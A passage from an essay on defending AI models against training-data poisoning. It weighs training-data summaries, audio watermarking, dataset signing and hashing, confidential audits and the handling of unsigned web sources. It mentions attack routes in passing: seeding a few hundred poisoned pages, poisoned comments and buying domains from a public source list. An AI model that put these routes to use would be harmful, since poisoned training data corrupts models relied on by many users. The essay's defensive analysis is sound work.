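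The summary would not have stopped any of the known attacks. A site with a few hundred poisoned pages would probably fall outside the top 10%, and the summary would not show individual comments on a listed news site. It might reveal that a model relied heavily on a large state publisher, and after a warning about a public data set, outsiders could use it to find out which models had trained on that data. Regulators can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but they won't check the data item by item.

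Early compliance was poor. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries in what they call an exhaustive search, and none came from a major provider. Enforcement began more than six months later, so this count may be out of date.

The duty to mark synthetic audio is meant to help people recognise generated speech. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has published guidelines and that a voluntary code of practice also exists. Marking could help expose a cloned voice if the cloning program complies, but it would not have stopped AudioHijack.

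### Cost, secrecy and unsigned sources

Critics can reasonably object that provenance costs too much. Hashing takes little computation, but a strict check discards many images that have only been resized. Training records add more overhead. If Liu and Sharma's maximum overhead of 19% also applied to a $100 million training run, it could add $19 million. A developer can reply that repeating a poisoned run would cost far more, but the strength of that argument depends on how likely the records are to prevent one. For most developers, signing data sets and keeping old versions of the model seems a better first investment than proving every update.

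Companies also want to keep their training data secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly for security, because an attacker could use a public list of sources to choose which domains to buy. A company could publish only a hash of the data set and let a trusted auditor inspect the contents. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce how much the auditor has to see. However, the more a company hides, the fewer people can notice false data. Proof that a model was trained on a secret data set gives outsiders no reason to think the data is clean.

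The objection about unsigned sources seems to me the hardest to answer in general, so it is better to limit what signatures are used for.

Rejecting everything unsigned would remove most of the web, including old pages and those from small publishers and people who can't safely identify themselves. Well-funded propagandists could easily sign all their output, so the remaining data could be worse. Developers can avoid this by treating a missing signature as missing information and reserving strict rules for data whose supply they control, such as a hospital's document store or a company's fine-tuning data. On the open web, they would still have to judge an unsigned page by its content and by whether independent sources support it.
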